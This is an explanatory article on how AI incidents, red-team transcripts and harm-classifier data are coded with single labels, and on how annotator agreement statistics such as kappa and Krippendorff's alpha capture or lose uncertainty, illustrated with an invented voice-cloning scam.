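# Single-Label Coding of AI Harms and Incidents, and the Uncertainty It Discards

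## What a single label records and what it leaves out

Single-label coding means placing each item in a collection into exactly one category. Statistical offices use it to assign jobs to occupations, and many people who track the harms of artificial intelligence use it too. They read a news story about an accident, a log of a conversation in which somebody tried to make a chatbot misbehave, or a single answer from a model, and assign it a category such as "fraud" or "hate speech". Researchers and officials then count the items in each category to see which harms are growing, and engineers use the labeled items to train software that screens AI systems for harmful content.

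The annotator is the person or language model that assigns the category. (Researchers in content analysis, the branch of social science that turns texts into countable data, call the annotator a coder.) An annotator often has reason to hesitate, because two categories fit or because the source leaves out a fact on which the choice depends. Only the chosen category goes into the file, so the hesitation is lost. Sometimes that loss doesn't matter. In other cases, how much it matters depends on why the annotator hesitated and how someone later uses the label.

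### The material

An incident record begins with journalism, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems allegedly did harm or nearly did. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, treat a report as evidence and the incident record as an editor's short, normalised account of the event. Ten articles about one crash therefore belong to one record. An annotator who categorises the incident knows only what was reported about it.

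Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to learn how it fails. Annotators read the full transcript of each attempt and decide whether the attack worked and what kind of harm the reply would have done. There is no victim, so the harm label is a judgement about what might have followed.

Companies that run AI systems also screen their traffic automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes filters and classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time for harmful or forbidden content. A harm classifier typically learns from examples labelled by annotators and reproduces their choices. The item may be only a sentence or two long, with little context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on evaluating subjective language tasks, notes that whether a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech depends on who wrote it.

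### One category or several

A single-label scheme gives each item exactly one category on a given dimension, so a record can carry one label for the harm and another for the cause and still be single-label on both. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort cases from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the models had to select a single category within each taxonomy, for instance one of seven broad domains of risk.

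A multi-label scheme lets an item take several categories on the same dimension. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) represents a multi-label classifier as a function f: X → 2ᴸ, which maps each item to a subset of a label set L. A single-label classifier would map each item to one element of L. With seven domains, an annotator has seven possible answers under a single-label scheme and 2⁷ − 1 = 127 under a scheme that allows any non-empty combination.

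Whether one label is enough depends on the categories. They are mutually exclusive if no item belongs to more than one of them, and exhaustive if every item belongs to at least one. Classifications used for official statistics must be both. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) requires mutual exclusivity, but exempts classifications meant only for analysis, where an item can appear in several places and users choose where they want it. If the categories are mutually exclusive, a correct single label fully records where the item belongs.

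A scheme can require one label per item even when its categories are not mutually exclusive. Such schemes usually handle the overlap with a primary-focus rule, under which annotators choose the category that best fits the item's main subject or harm. The label then records which category ranked first, but not whether any others applied. *Set-valued classification* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can return more than one answer, describes something similar in image data. An expert looks at a photograph of several objects and reports the first one they notice, so the collection method alone turns a multi-label problem into a single-label one. ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, has one class per picture.

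### A cloned voice

The following incident and the scheme used to classify it are invented. In March, a voice message spreads on a messaging service. The speaker sounds like a country's finance minister, urges listeners to put their savings into a new investment platform, and says the treasury guarantees the returns. Forty people pay in, the platform disappears, and the minister denies making the recording. Three newspapers cover the case. Forensic analysts tell one of them that the scammers cloned the minister's voice with AI, but no reporter finds out which system the scammers used.

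An editor building a record fills in one field for the harm and another for the system's behaviour, applying a primary-focus rule to both. The options for harm are "fraud", "impersonation", "misinformation", "privacy violation" and "other". The options for the system's behaviour are "worked as designed", "safeguard failed" and "other".

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Title | Cloned Voice of Finance Minister Reportedly Used in Investment Scam |
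| Deployer | Scammers |
| Harmed parties | Scam victims; public officials |
| Implicated system | Voice cloning technology |
| System behaviour | Worked as designed |
| Harm category | Fraud |

Much of this follows the real database's rules for editors. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter a role such as "scammers" when they don't have a name, to reserve "voice cloning technology" for cases where a source establishes that somebody imitated a particular voice, and not to guess a developer from market share. "Fraud" is also a defensible label, and the field for harmed parties preserves a little of the remaining information because it takes several values. But someone who filters the database by harm category sees only the word "fraud", which could describe quite different situations.

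### Why the annotator hesitated

The simplest possibility is that several harms occurred. Forty people lost money, somebody impersonated a minister, and listeners were misled about a state guarantee. An annotator who is certain of all this must still discard two of the three categories. The remedy is to allow more labels, since more evidence or more annotators would not help. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) notes that an incident can have multiple harms in the taxonomy written for the AI Incident Database by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

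Another option is to split the question into separate fields. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to software for coding texts, the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff wants codes to exclude one another within a "semantic domain", a set of concepts of the same kind such as colours or illnesses, and expects a single passage to involve several domains. On that view, the invented scheme has a design fault, because impersonation is a method, fraud is a purpose and misinformation describes the content of the message, so each should have its own field. Separate fields would solve much of the problem here, but a field for harm alone would still have to hold both the investors' losses and the damage to the minister's reputation.

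"Worked as designed" has a different defect. The public does not know which system made the recording, so annotators cannot tell from the three articles whether its provider had a safeguard against cloning public figures, or whether the scammers got round one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls this problem impossibility, meaning that the data do not contain enough information to determine the annotation. It suggests re-processing the data or filtering it. Filtering suits a training set better than an incident database, where it would mean deleting an event because journalists lacked a fact. Settling the label requires more evidence, perhaps from a later court case, and until that arrives the label should be marked as provisional. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has such marks, "known" and "potential", which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents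 from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls confidence modifiers.

An "other" category is a poor substitute for separate "unspecified" and "both" labels. The AI Incident Database describes a taxonomy of causes with an "other" category that covers risks whose intent was not specified, as well as risks that can arise with or without intent. Counting the "other" entries therefore combines missing information with findings that both answers apply.

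If five annotators read the three articles, three might choose fraud, one impersonation and one misinformation. They might disagree because they interpret the categories differently. If the codebook defines impersonation as "using AI to imitate a real person" and has no rule for imitation in the service of theft, each annotator has to decide alone how to code it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the example of "Berlin decided", where Berlin could be a location or, since the city's name can stand for a government, an organisation. A clearer definition resolves this kind of disagreement.

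Clearer instructions help less when annotators understand the rule but weigh the event differently. One may consider the main harm to be the loss of forty people's savings, and another the damage to public trust in ministers' statements. Harvey and colleagues call this subjectivity and distinguish it from ambiguity, but they list the same remedies for both: better instructions and a refined schema. An instruction to always put financial loss first would raise agreement, but it would do so by overruling annotators whose judgement was no worse than anyone else's. Perspectivist researchers, whose methods Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey in *Beyond Consensus*, would rather keep the differing views as data. A ministry that needs a tie-break for its paperwork can reasonably write one, but that rule would discard the disagreement that someone studying public views of voice cloning needs to see.

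Annotators can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. An annotator who accidentally picks "privacy violation" because it sits next to "misinformation" in the menu has expressed no view about the scam. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish such errors from honest differences of reading. It defines a rater's stable response set as the options the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully, and treats any difference between that set and the options the rater actually ticks as error. If asked again next week, the annotator who slipped will probably change the answer, while the one who worries about public trust probably won't. Managers can address errors by retraining annotators, giving them feedback and, eventually, removing careless ones. Applying these measures to honest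 differences of reading teaches annotators to guess what the others will choose.

Xu and Jurgens cite another division, by Sandri and colleagues, into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues add the annotator's identity, as when a language model answers a question meant to elicit human preferences. Neither list covers an item that does several kinds of harm, probably because both start from disagreement or wrong answers, and annotators can agree completely about such an item.

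Disagreement can also have several causes at once, and the votes alone do not show which ones were present. Three votes for fraud, one for impersonation and one for misinformation could come from an event that involved more than one kind of harm, a vague codebook, a difference in values or two careless clicks. Any coefficient that measures agreement beyond chance would be the same in each case because it is calculated only from the votes.

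### From a choice to a count

A label passes through several hands before anyone publishes a number. For the invented incident the path looks like this:

| Step | What somebody knows beforehand | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | One annotator finds fraud, impersonation and misinformation all reasonable | Fraud |
| Merging | Five annotators chose fraud (3), impersonation (1), misinformation (1) | Fraud |
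| Storage | The merged label, the five votes, the annotators' notes, the gap in the reporting | Fraud, in one field |
| Training | The stored field | Fraud: yes; every other category: no |
| Counting | The stored field | One more case of fraud |

At the first step, the annotator usually faces a forced choice, a question that requires one option even if more than one seems reasonable. The options the annotator considers reasonable form the response set, which a forced choice does not record. Merging starts from the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each category, which here is 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Majority vote or adjudication then produces a gold label, the single answer that later users treat as correct. In adjudication, the annotators resolve their disagreement through discussion or a further annotator decides. If a single language model does all the labelling, there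 are no labels to merge.

Information lost when an annotator chooses one label is harder to recover than information lost when the annotators' votes are merged. A team can avoid the second loss by keeping the votes, and Harvey and colleagues list whether to retain all the annotations or aggregate them as a decision every team faces. But kept votes cannot restore a response set that nobody elicited. Suppose all five annotators see three harms in the scam and, following the primary-focus rule, all choose fraud. The distribution is then 100 per cent fraud, which reflects certainty about which harm was primary, but a later user can easily mistake it for certainty that fraud was the only harm.

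Later users who do not go back to the articles have only what the database stores. If it has one field for harm and none for votes or a confidence modifier, the engineer and the statistician both start with only the label "fraud". When the engineer trains a classifier on it in the ordinary way, the record serves as an example of fraud and, by default, as an example of something that is not impersonation. The statistician uses the label to estimate prevalence, the share of incidents in each category. The cloned-voice scam adds one to the fraud count and nothing to the impersonation count. If every investment scam that year had used a cloned voice and annotators had coded each one the same way, those scams would still have added nothing to the impersonation count.

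## Why content analysis asks for exclusive categories, and how agreement is measured

Content analysts know that a single label leaves things out, but most accept the loss because they want labels that other people can reproduce. Suppose one team reports twelve AI incidents involving impersonation, and a second team, using the same articles and instructions, reports thirty. A reader can learn little about impersonation from either figure, since each may depend more on the team than on the incidents. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, treat the first question about any coded data as whether the labels come from the quirks of the people who assigned them or from something in the material that others would also find.

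### Reproducibility as a minimum

Krippendorff separates three properties that people often call reliability. Labels are stable if the same annotator assigns them again on a second reading, replicable if independent annotators assign them from the same instructions, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the best evidence, but a trusted standard rarely exists, so content analysts usually test replicability. Running one language model twice over the same incidents tests only stability, since a model that labels every voice-cloning incident as fraud would do so both times.

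For this test, annotators must work alone, use only the written instructions, and be ordinary enough that other people could replace them. Krippendorff warns that agreement comes out too high if the annotators are close acquaintances, receive undocumented training or settle their doubts by consensus. A team that discusses its hard cases may agree on nearly everything because its members share understandings that are not in the codebook. These discussions may well improve the final labels, but agreement measured afterwards is weak evidence that a new team could reproduce them.

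Readers of the published data also depend on annotators agreeing. Krippendorff describes perfect replicability as a state in which an analyst can use the coding instructions in reverse, working out from a label what it represents. An official who reads that 40 cases were labeled "fraud" has only the label and the codebook to interpret that number. If annotators using the same codebook could not agree on what counted as fraud, the official cannot know what the 40 cases have in common.

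Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong. Artstein (2012) compares annotation to a thermometer, which can give consistent readings and still be badly calibrated. Annotators who agree have learned the same instructions, which may be poor. Still, content analysts have traditionally held that nobody can draw valid conclusions from the data without reliability, however thoughtful the individual annotators were.

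### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

*Content Analysis*, a 1996 guide for evaluators at the US General Accounting Office (GAO), states that categories must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Evaluators may misclassify information if categories overlap, and may leave some unrecorded if there are gaps. Overlap also makes agreement harder to interpret. If "fraud" and "impersonation" overlap, two annotators can both follow the codebook and still choose differently, and an ordinary agreement coefficient treats this the same way as a misclick. With exclusive categories, a mismatch means that at least one annotator must be wrong.

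Exclusive categories also keep the arithmetic simple. If every item has one category, the category counts add up to the number of items. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) argues for allowing several categories per item, but concedes that the counts then no longer add up to the number of items, and that the categories may lose their statistical independence because some tend to occur together.

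The GAO guide shows how evaluators satisfy the rule. In a study of possible censorship at *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the US military, they sorted news stories into four politically sensitive topics and "other". They also rated the image of the military in each story as negative, neutral, positive or "mixed". Adding "other" and "mixed" gives every story a category. "Mixed" is reasonably informative there, because a reader can guess that it means some good and some bad. A "mixed" category for AI harms would also satisfy the rule, but readers couldn't tell from it which harms had occurred.

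The size of the item also affects agreement. According to the guide, a paragraph sometimes contains too many ideas for annotators to place it consistently in one category, and coding whole texts is "almost always unreliable". This warning applies to labeling AI incidents and red-team transcripts, because giving a single label to an event covered in ten articles, or to a long conversation, is whole-text coding.

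Krippendorff requires codes to exclude one another only within a semantic domain, which removes many of the conflicts. *ICA*, a manual page on inter-coder agreement for the coding software ATLAS.ti, gives the example of a respondent who is angry with her mother and has adjusted her expectations. The passage takes one code for the emotion, one for the person and one for the coping strategy, so the coder does not have to choose between them. The coder would have to choose if a researcher put "anger", "mother" and "adjust expectations" into one menu and asked for the best fit. The menu of harms in the invented incident scheme has much the same fault.

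Separate fields also let a team measure agreement on each one and see which definitions need rewriting. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova describe a study in which two annotators coded 274 tourist photographs of Russia on nine dimensions, choosing one value on each. Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient explained below, was 0.95 for whether a photograph showed a natural landscape but only 0.62 for whether the space was touristic, residential or private.

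Two codes from the same domain can still both apply to one passage. The ATLAS.ti manual forbids coding a passage as both "surprise" and "fear", and advises the annotator to split it into two quotations and code each separately. This works if the respondent mentions surprise in one sentence and fear in the next, but not for the cloned-voice scam, where one recording did two kinds of harm. Krippendorff attributes double codes within a domain to annotators who are careless, uncertain or unable to decide, or to ambiguous instructions. None of these explanations covers an annotator who selects two harms because both occurred.

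A strict follower of the rule could answer that "harm" is then too broad to be one domain, and split it into yes-or-no fields such as "financial loss" and "damage to reputation". Each field would have exclusive values, but an incident could get a yes in several of them, which makes the scheme multi-label. The exclusivity rule therefore allows multi-label coding and only rules out asking annotators to choose between things that can both be true.

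### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items on which two annotators match divided by the number they both coded. Its weakness is that annotators can match by luck, and luck does better when one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall label frequencies but assigned the labels without looking at the items. It equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

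Two annotators might sort 100 incidents into "fraud" and "other" and agree on 80. Each annotator chooses "fraud" for 50 incidents in the balanced case and for 90 in the skewed case.

| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "fraud" | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose "other" | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Pₒ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pₑ | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| κ | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

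The second row shows why kappa is negative despite 80 per cent agreement, a result people sometimes treat as a flaw in the formula. Each annotator found ten incidents that were not fraud, and the two sets had none in common. Someone who wanted to study the "other" incidents would get entirely different cases depending on which annotator they asked.

Percent agreement is almost useless when a category is rare. The computational linguist Ron Artstein describes a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98 per cent of the text, but their kappa would be about −0.01. Many kinds of AI harm are rare in the collections that people search for them, so percent agreement can easily be misleading there too.

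Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for a different reason. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, so a systematic difference between annotators can raise the score. Suppose that in the balanced case one annotator had chosen "fraud" 60 times and the other 40 times, and that in all twenty disagreements only the first had chosen it. They would still agree on 80 incidents, but Pₑ would fall to 0.48 and kappa would rise to 0.62, although the annotators now plainly have different ideas of what fraud is. The increase is small here, and kappa remains very widely used.

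### Partial disagreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike. Weighted kappa lets the researcher decide that some are worse than others:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼpᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼaᵢbⱼ

pᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first annotator put in category i and the second put in category j. aᵢ is the share of all items that the first annotator put in category i, and bⱼ is the share that the second put in category j. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero for a match and grows with the seriousness of the mismatch. For landscape photographs, Kirilenko and Stepchenkova suggest that confusing deciduous with coniferous forest should get a smaller weight than confusing forest with farmland. Each annotator still chooses one category, so an annotator who sees both kinds of tree has to leave one out.

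Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between labels that annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average difference between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For ordered or numerical values, it grows with the distance between them. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so not every annotator has to code every item.

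With two annotators, two categories and no missing labels, the formula reduces to α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁), where d is the number of items on which they disagree, n is the total number of labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the number of times the pair used each category. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a case in which Meg and Owen judge ten items and disagree on four. They use one value fourteen times and the other six times, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or about 0.10, which means their 60 per cent agreement was barely better than chance. For the hundred incidents in the table, alpha is 0.60 and −0.11, the same as kappa to two decimals. In the case where the annotators differ systematically, alpha is still 0.60.

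The choice of difference function can matter more than the choice between kappa and alpha. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five annotators rate 40 newspaper articles on how strong a political challenger looks, on a scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha is 0.48 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories but 0.76 when they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements are only one step apart. Treating severity ratings of AI harms as ranks could raise alpha in the same way. Types of harm have no natural order, so a researcher who wants to count a choice between fraud and impersonation as only a partial disagreement has to justify the weight.

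### How much agreement is enough

*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) reviews the rules of thumb for acceptable agreement. Landis and Koch's lenient 1977 scale accepts a kappa above 0.4. Krippendorff asks for an alpha above 0.8, and many researchers settle for 0.67. The balanced annotators, with 0.60, would pass the first test and fail the other two. These thresholds are conventions, and Krippendorff himself accepts that different circumstances may call for different standards. Baden and colleagues also quote Craggs and Wood's warning that there is no "magic threshold".

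The same threshold can also require different levels of raw agreement. To reach a kappa of 0.80, the two annotators would have to agree on 90 out of 100 incidents in the balanced case and about 96 in the skewed case.

An estimate from a small sample is uncertain too. In *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (2006), Krippendorff recommends resampling the pairs of labels thousands of times to see how much alpha varies, and suggests a minimum alpha of 0.800. Hayes and Krippendorff do this resampling for the 40 newspaper articles, where alpha was 0.76, and get a 95 per cent interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that true reliability is below 0.80 is about 95 per cent, and the chance that it is below 0.70 is about 1 per cent. They add that it is irrelevant whether agreement is statistically significantly better than chance, because data can be better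 than random and still be far too noisy to use.

How much coding error is acceptable depends on what an analyst wants to find. Baden and colleagues cite simulations by Geiß in which fairly weak reliability was sometimes good enough in large samples, while detecting subtle patterns in small samples required high agreement. An analyst comparing two large and very different groups of incidents can tolerate more error than one looking for a slight rise in a rare harm. A large sample helps most when the errors are random. Baden and colleagues warn that mistakes by computational tools always follow some pattern, so a language model that labels ten thousand incidents may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times.

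### Reliability with several labels

Annotators can give an item several labels and still be reliable, provided they tend to give it the same ones. For a long time researchers had no practical way to measure this. *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016) extended alpha to cover it, and *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data* (Drake, 2026) documents free software that computes the extended alpha. The software distinguishes an item that an annotator examined and left without labels, which in harm data means the annotator found no harm, from one that the annotator never coded.

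All such measures need a way to calculate the distance between two sets of labels. Suppose that for the cloned-voice scam annotator A ticks fraud and impersonation, while B ticks fraud, impersonation and misinformation. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels used by either annotator, so here it is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. *Measuring agreement on set-valued items (MASI) for semantic and pragmatic annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced MASI, which multiplies the Jaccard overlap by a second factor before subtracting it from 1. This factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. B's set contains A's, so the MASI distance is 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 0.56. In Krippendorff's ATLAS.ti guide, the distance is the number of labels that only one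 annotator used divided by the total number of labels the two gave, which here is 1/(2 + 3) = 0.20.

Any of these distances can serve as the difference function in alpha. Here are four invented incidents:

| Incident | Annotator A | Annotator B | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned minister | Fraud, impersonation | Fraud, impersonation, misinformation | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Fake online shop | Fraud | Fraud | 0 | 0 |
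| Leaked chat logs | Privacy violation | Privacy violation | 0 | 0 |
| Fabricated interview | Misinformation | Misinformation, impersonation | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With Jaccard distances, the average difference within an incident is 0.21. Across all 28 pairs of the eight label sets, regardless of incident, it is 0.78. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.21/0.78 = 0.73. It is 0.63 with MASI distances, and would be 0.46 if only identical sets counted as agreement. Krippendorff and Craggs calculate chance agreement differently, so their coefficient would generally give another value. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted coefficients of the alpha type may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but they admit that the values are even harder to interpret. A threshold of 0.8 for ordinary alpha does not apply to a set-based alpha, and a team should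 specify its distance measure before it sees the results.

If a primary-focus rule had led both annotators to choose fraud, fraud, privacy violation and misinformation, alpha would be a perfect 1.00. They would still disagree about whether the scam involved misinformation and whether the fabricated interview involved impersonation, but their single labels would not record either disagreement.

Fuzzy kappa, which Kirilenko and Stepchenkova adapted from research on maps and medical images, handles sets by giving each category a weight between 0 and 1. Agreement on an item is the sum of the smaller of the two annotators' weights for each category. If A splits the scam equally between fraud and impersonation, and B splits it equally between those two and a third category, the smaller weight is one third for both fraud and impersonation, so their agreement is 0.67. The average over all items replaces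 Pₒ in Cohen's formula, and Pₑ is adjusted to match. When every annotator chooses one category per item, the result is ordinary kappa.

Kirilenko and Stepchenkova tested fuzzy kappa on 100 official tourism photographs of Peru, which two annotators described with up to four of twenty categories each. Fuzzy kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.76 when only each annotator's first choice was counted. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.75 to 0.87 and 0.67 to 0.85, overlap heavily, so the difference is weak evidence that people agree more when they can choose several categories. The single-choice figure is also hypothetical, because the annotators knew they could add more categories and had no rule for which to put first. The study does show that annotators can assign several labels per item and still agree well.

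Exclusive categories do have drawbacks. Baden and colleagues quote Krippendorff and Craggs as rejecting instructions to record only the most prominent attribute, which amounts to rejecting the primary-focus rule. But Baden and colleagues also warn that annotators are much less reliable at deciding whether a variable applies at all than at choosing among its values, and a multi-label scheme requires many more of those harder decisions. It also loses the relation between labels, so "fraud, impersonation" does not record that the impersonation was the means of the fraud.

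### Disagreement that belongs to the text

Baden and colleagues argue that some disagreement between coders accurately reflects a text with more than one meaning, though they accept that some comes from slips and personal bias. They call the first kind valid disagreement. Everything described so far treats disagreement as at least a partial defect, and they think that coefficients which count valid disagreement as error push researchers to increase reliability in ways that reduce validity.

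Some texts give annotators too little information. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a commenter on an Israeli news site asked whether it was strange that doctors and nurses had not caught the virus and died. The comment may or may not allude to a conspiracy theory, depending on what the reader assumes about the commenter. Telling annotators to code only explicit references would raise agreement, but in the study this example comes from, the vast majority of relevant comments were ambiguous. Other texts have several meanings at once. A Palestinian protest sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948" borrows the last words of George Floyd, whom a Minnesota police officer murdered in 2020. Annotators can easily agree that the sign criticises Israel but reasonably disagree about whether it also criticises the United States. The cloned-voice scam has both problems, since the articles don't mention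 safeguards and the recording caused more than one kind of harm.

Baden and colleagues also include cases in which the text is clear but the coding scheme allows two ways to record it. The politician Stacey Abrams predicted that Donald Trump "will likely not win" the 2020 election. An annotator could correctly code this as either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. The team added a rule for such negations, which made the coding more consistent, but predictions with the same meaning then received different codes depending on their wording.

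One proposed remedy is to have many annotators code the same texts, estimate how much of their disagreement comes from the texts themselves, and discount that part when calculating reliability. Studies that now fail the usual reliability thresholds might then pass.

A researcher with a bad codebook and an alpha of 0.5 could defend the result by claiming that the disagreement was valid. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, had already argued against qualitative researchers who used the difficulty of measuring reliability as an excuse for ignoring it. He accepted that a text can have several interpretations, but wanted other analysts to be able to find the same ones. By that standard, "this incident is both fraud and impersonation" is a good finding if independent annotators keep reaching it, and a much stronger one than "annotators disagree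 about this incident."

Baden and colleagues would agree that replication is needed. They treat disagreement as valid when the same texts divide annotators whoever the annotators are, whereas a personal bias shows up in one annotator's labels across texts. This is a good way to rule out carelessness and bias, but it does not rule out a vague codebook. If the codebook never says how to code imitation used for theft, every new group of annotators will split over cloned-voice scams and agree about leaked chat logs. The disagreement will recur on the same texts, even though a better definition would remove it.

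Baden and colleagues say themselves that disagreement like that in the Abrams example arises from fitting the text to the categories. A single scale for Trump's chance of winning would have removed the disagreement by putting "likely defeat" and "unlikely victory" at the same point. If researchers could discount all recurring disagreement, a vaguer codebook would give them more to discount, and the adjusted score would hide the problem that the coefficient is meant to detect. Baden and colleagues recommend reading the disputed cases closely to judge whether each reading is defensible, and the adjustment is hard to trust without that step.

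### Finding out which it is

A team can learn much about why annotators disagree by retraining them and measuring agreement again, changing one thing at a time. It can first give the same annotators the same incidents a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Labels that change at random suggest slips. A new group can then code the same incidents using the same written instructions. If the new group splits over the same cases, carelessness and the quirks of a few individuals are unlikely explanations. For large collections, Baden and colleagues suggest a design that takes less work, in which two annotators code every text and many annotators code a small share.

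The next step is to rewrite the disputed definition and measure agreement again, preferably with new annotators and new incidents. The original annotators may have learned from the discussion what answer the team wants, so their agreement could reflect more than what is in the codebook. If they disagreed because a fact was missing, rewriting the definition will not help, but adding the fact will. For example, the team could add that the voice-cloning provider had a safeguard and that the scammers bypassed it, then see whether annotators still split over "worked as designed".

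When agreement rises after a team rewrites its coding instructions, the new wording may have made the categories clearer, or it may only have told annotators which of two correct answers to give, as a rule that always puts financial loss first does. To find out which happened, the team can ask annotators, before and after the change, to tick every category that applies and then mark the main one. Clearer definitions should make the ticked sets more similar. If only the main choices converge, the new rule has settled which harm annotators put first, but the incidents still involve the other harms.

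## What happens when one annotator must choose between several reasonable labels

An annotator who finds two labels reasonable but can give only one has to break the tie, and people do this differently. Two content moderators can agree about what a message might mean and still submit opposite labels. One may pick "harmful" when in doubt because missing a threat seems worse than deleting a joke, while the other picks "not harmful" because the guidelines require clear evidence.

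Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) modelled this step mathematically in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the work that defined the stable response set. The paper is about judge systems, which are language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems. Evaluators usually decide whether to trust a judge system by comparing its labels with human ones, so they need to know what a human label means.

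### From several reasonable labels to one

In the model, every annotator starts from a stable response set, which contains the labels they would find reasonable after reading carefully. If the question is whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, the set can be "harmful" alone, "not harmful" alone, or both. The annotator may then make a mistake, such as overlooking one meaning of the reply, that changes the set. The result is the observed response set, which the annotator would give if asked for every reasonable option. Under forced choice, the annotator picks one option from this observed set.

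For one item and a whole group of annotators, the model is a single equation:

O = F(Eθ*)

- θ* lists the share of annotators who hold each stable response set.
- E gives, for each stable set, the probability that an annotator ends up with each observed set. If nobody makes mistakes, E changes nothing.
- F gives, for each observed set, the probability that an annotator picks each option. Nobody picks an option from outside the set.
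- O lists the share of annotators who pick each option, which is the label distribution under forced choice.

Guerdan and colleagues derive the equation from two assumptions. Error independence means that annotators with the same stable set for an item have the same chance of making any particular mistake. Forced-choice independence means that, for a given item and observed set, the label picked does not depend on the annotator's identity or stable set.

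Both assumptions are easy to doubt. An annotator reading the three-hundredth transcript of the day probably makes more mistakes than one who has just started, and one who doesn't know a slang term will miss its meaning every time. The two moderators violate forced-choice independence because they have the same two options in mind and each habitually picks one of them. Guerdan and colleagues accept that real annotators may be less alike than the model requires.

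### How tie-breaking changes the count

Suppose that, for one reply, 40 per cent of annotators find only "harmful" reasonable, 30 per cent find only "not harmful" reasonable, and 30 per cent find both reasonable. Nobody makes mistakes. Let β be the share of these undecided annotators who pick "harmful" when they have to choose. Then:

share picking "harmful" = 0.40 + 0.30β

The share of "harmful" labels ranges from 40 per cent, if undecided annotators never pick "harmful", to 70 per cent, if they always do. It reaches 50 per cent at β = 1/3. With a β of 0.3, the share is 49 per cent, so a majority vote would label the reply "not harmful" even though 70 per cent of annotators think "harmful" is a reasonable label.

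An analyst who sees only the picks has to work backwards, and the picks fit many different groups. Here are five groups in which 55 per cent pick "harmful":

| Only "harmful" | Only "not harmful" | Both | β | Pick "harmful" | Would tick "harmful" if allowed several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0% | any | 55% | 55% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 55% | 70% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 0 | 55% | 85% |
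| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.50 | 55% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.55 | 55% | 100% |

The share of undecided annotators could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Hiring more annotators wouldn't narrow that range, because it would only make the 55 per cent estimate more precise.

Knowing β wouldn't reveal how many annotators were undecided either. A hundred undecided annotators who split evenly produce the same labels as fifty who are sure the reply is harmful and fifty who are sure it is not. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, when annotators make no mistakes, an analyst can recover the response sets from the picks only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it offers exactly one option for each possible response set. A question with two options and three possible response sets is not fully specified.

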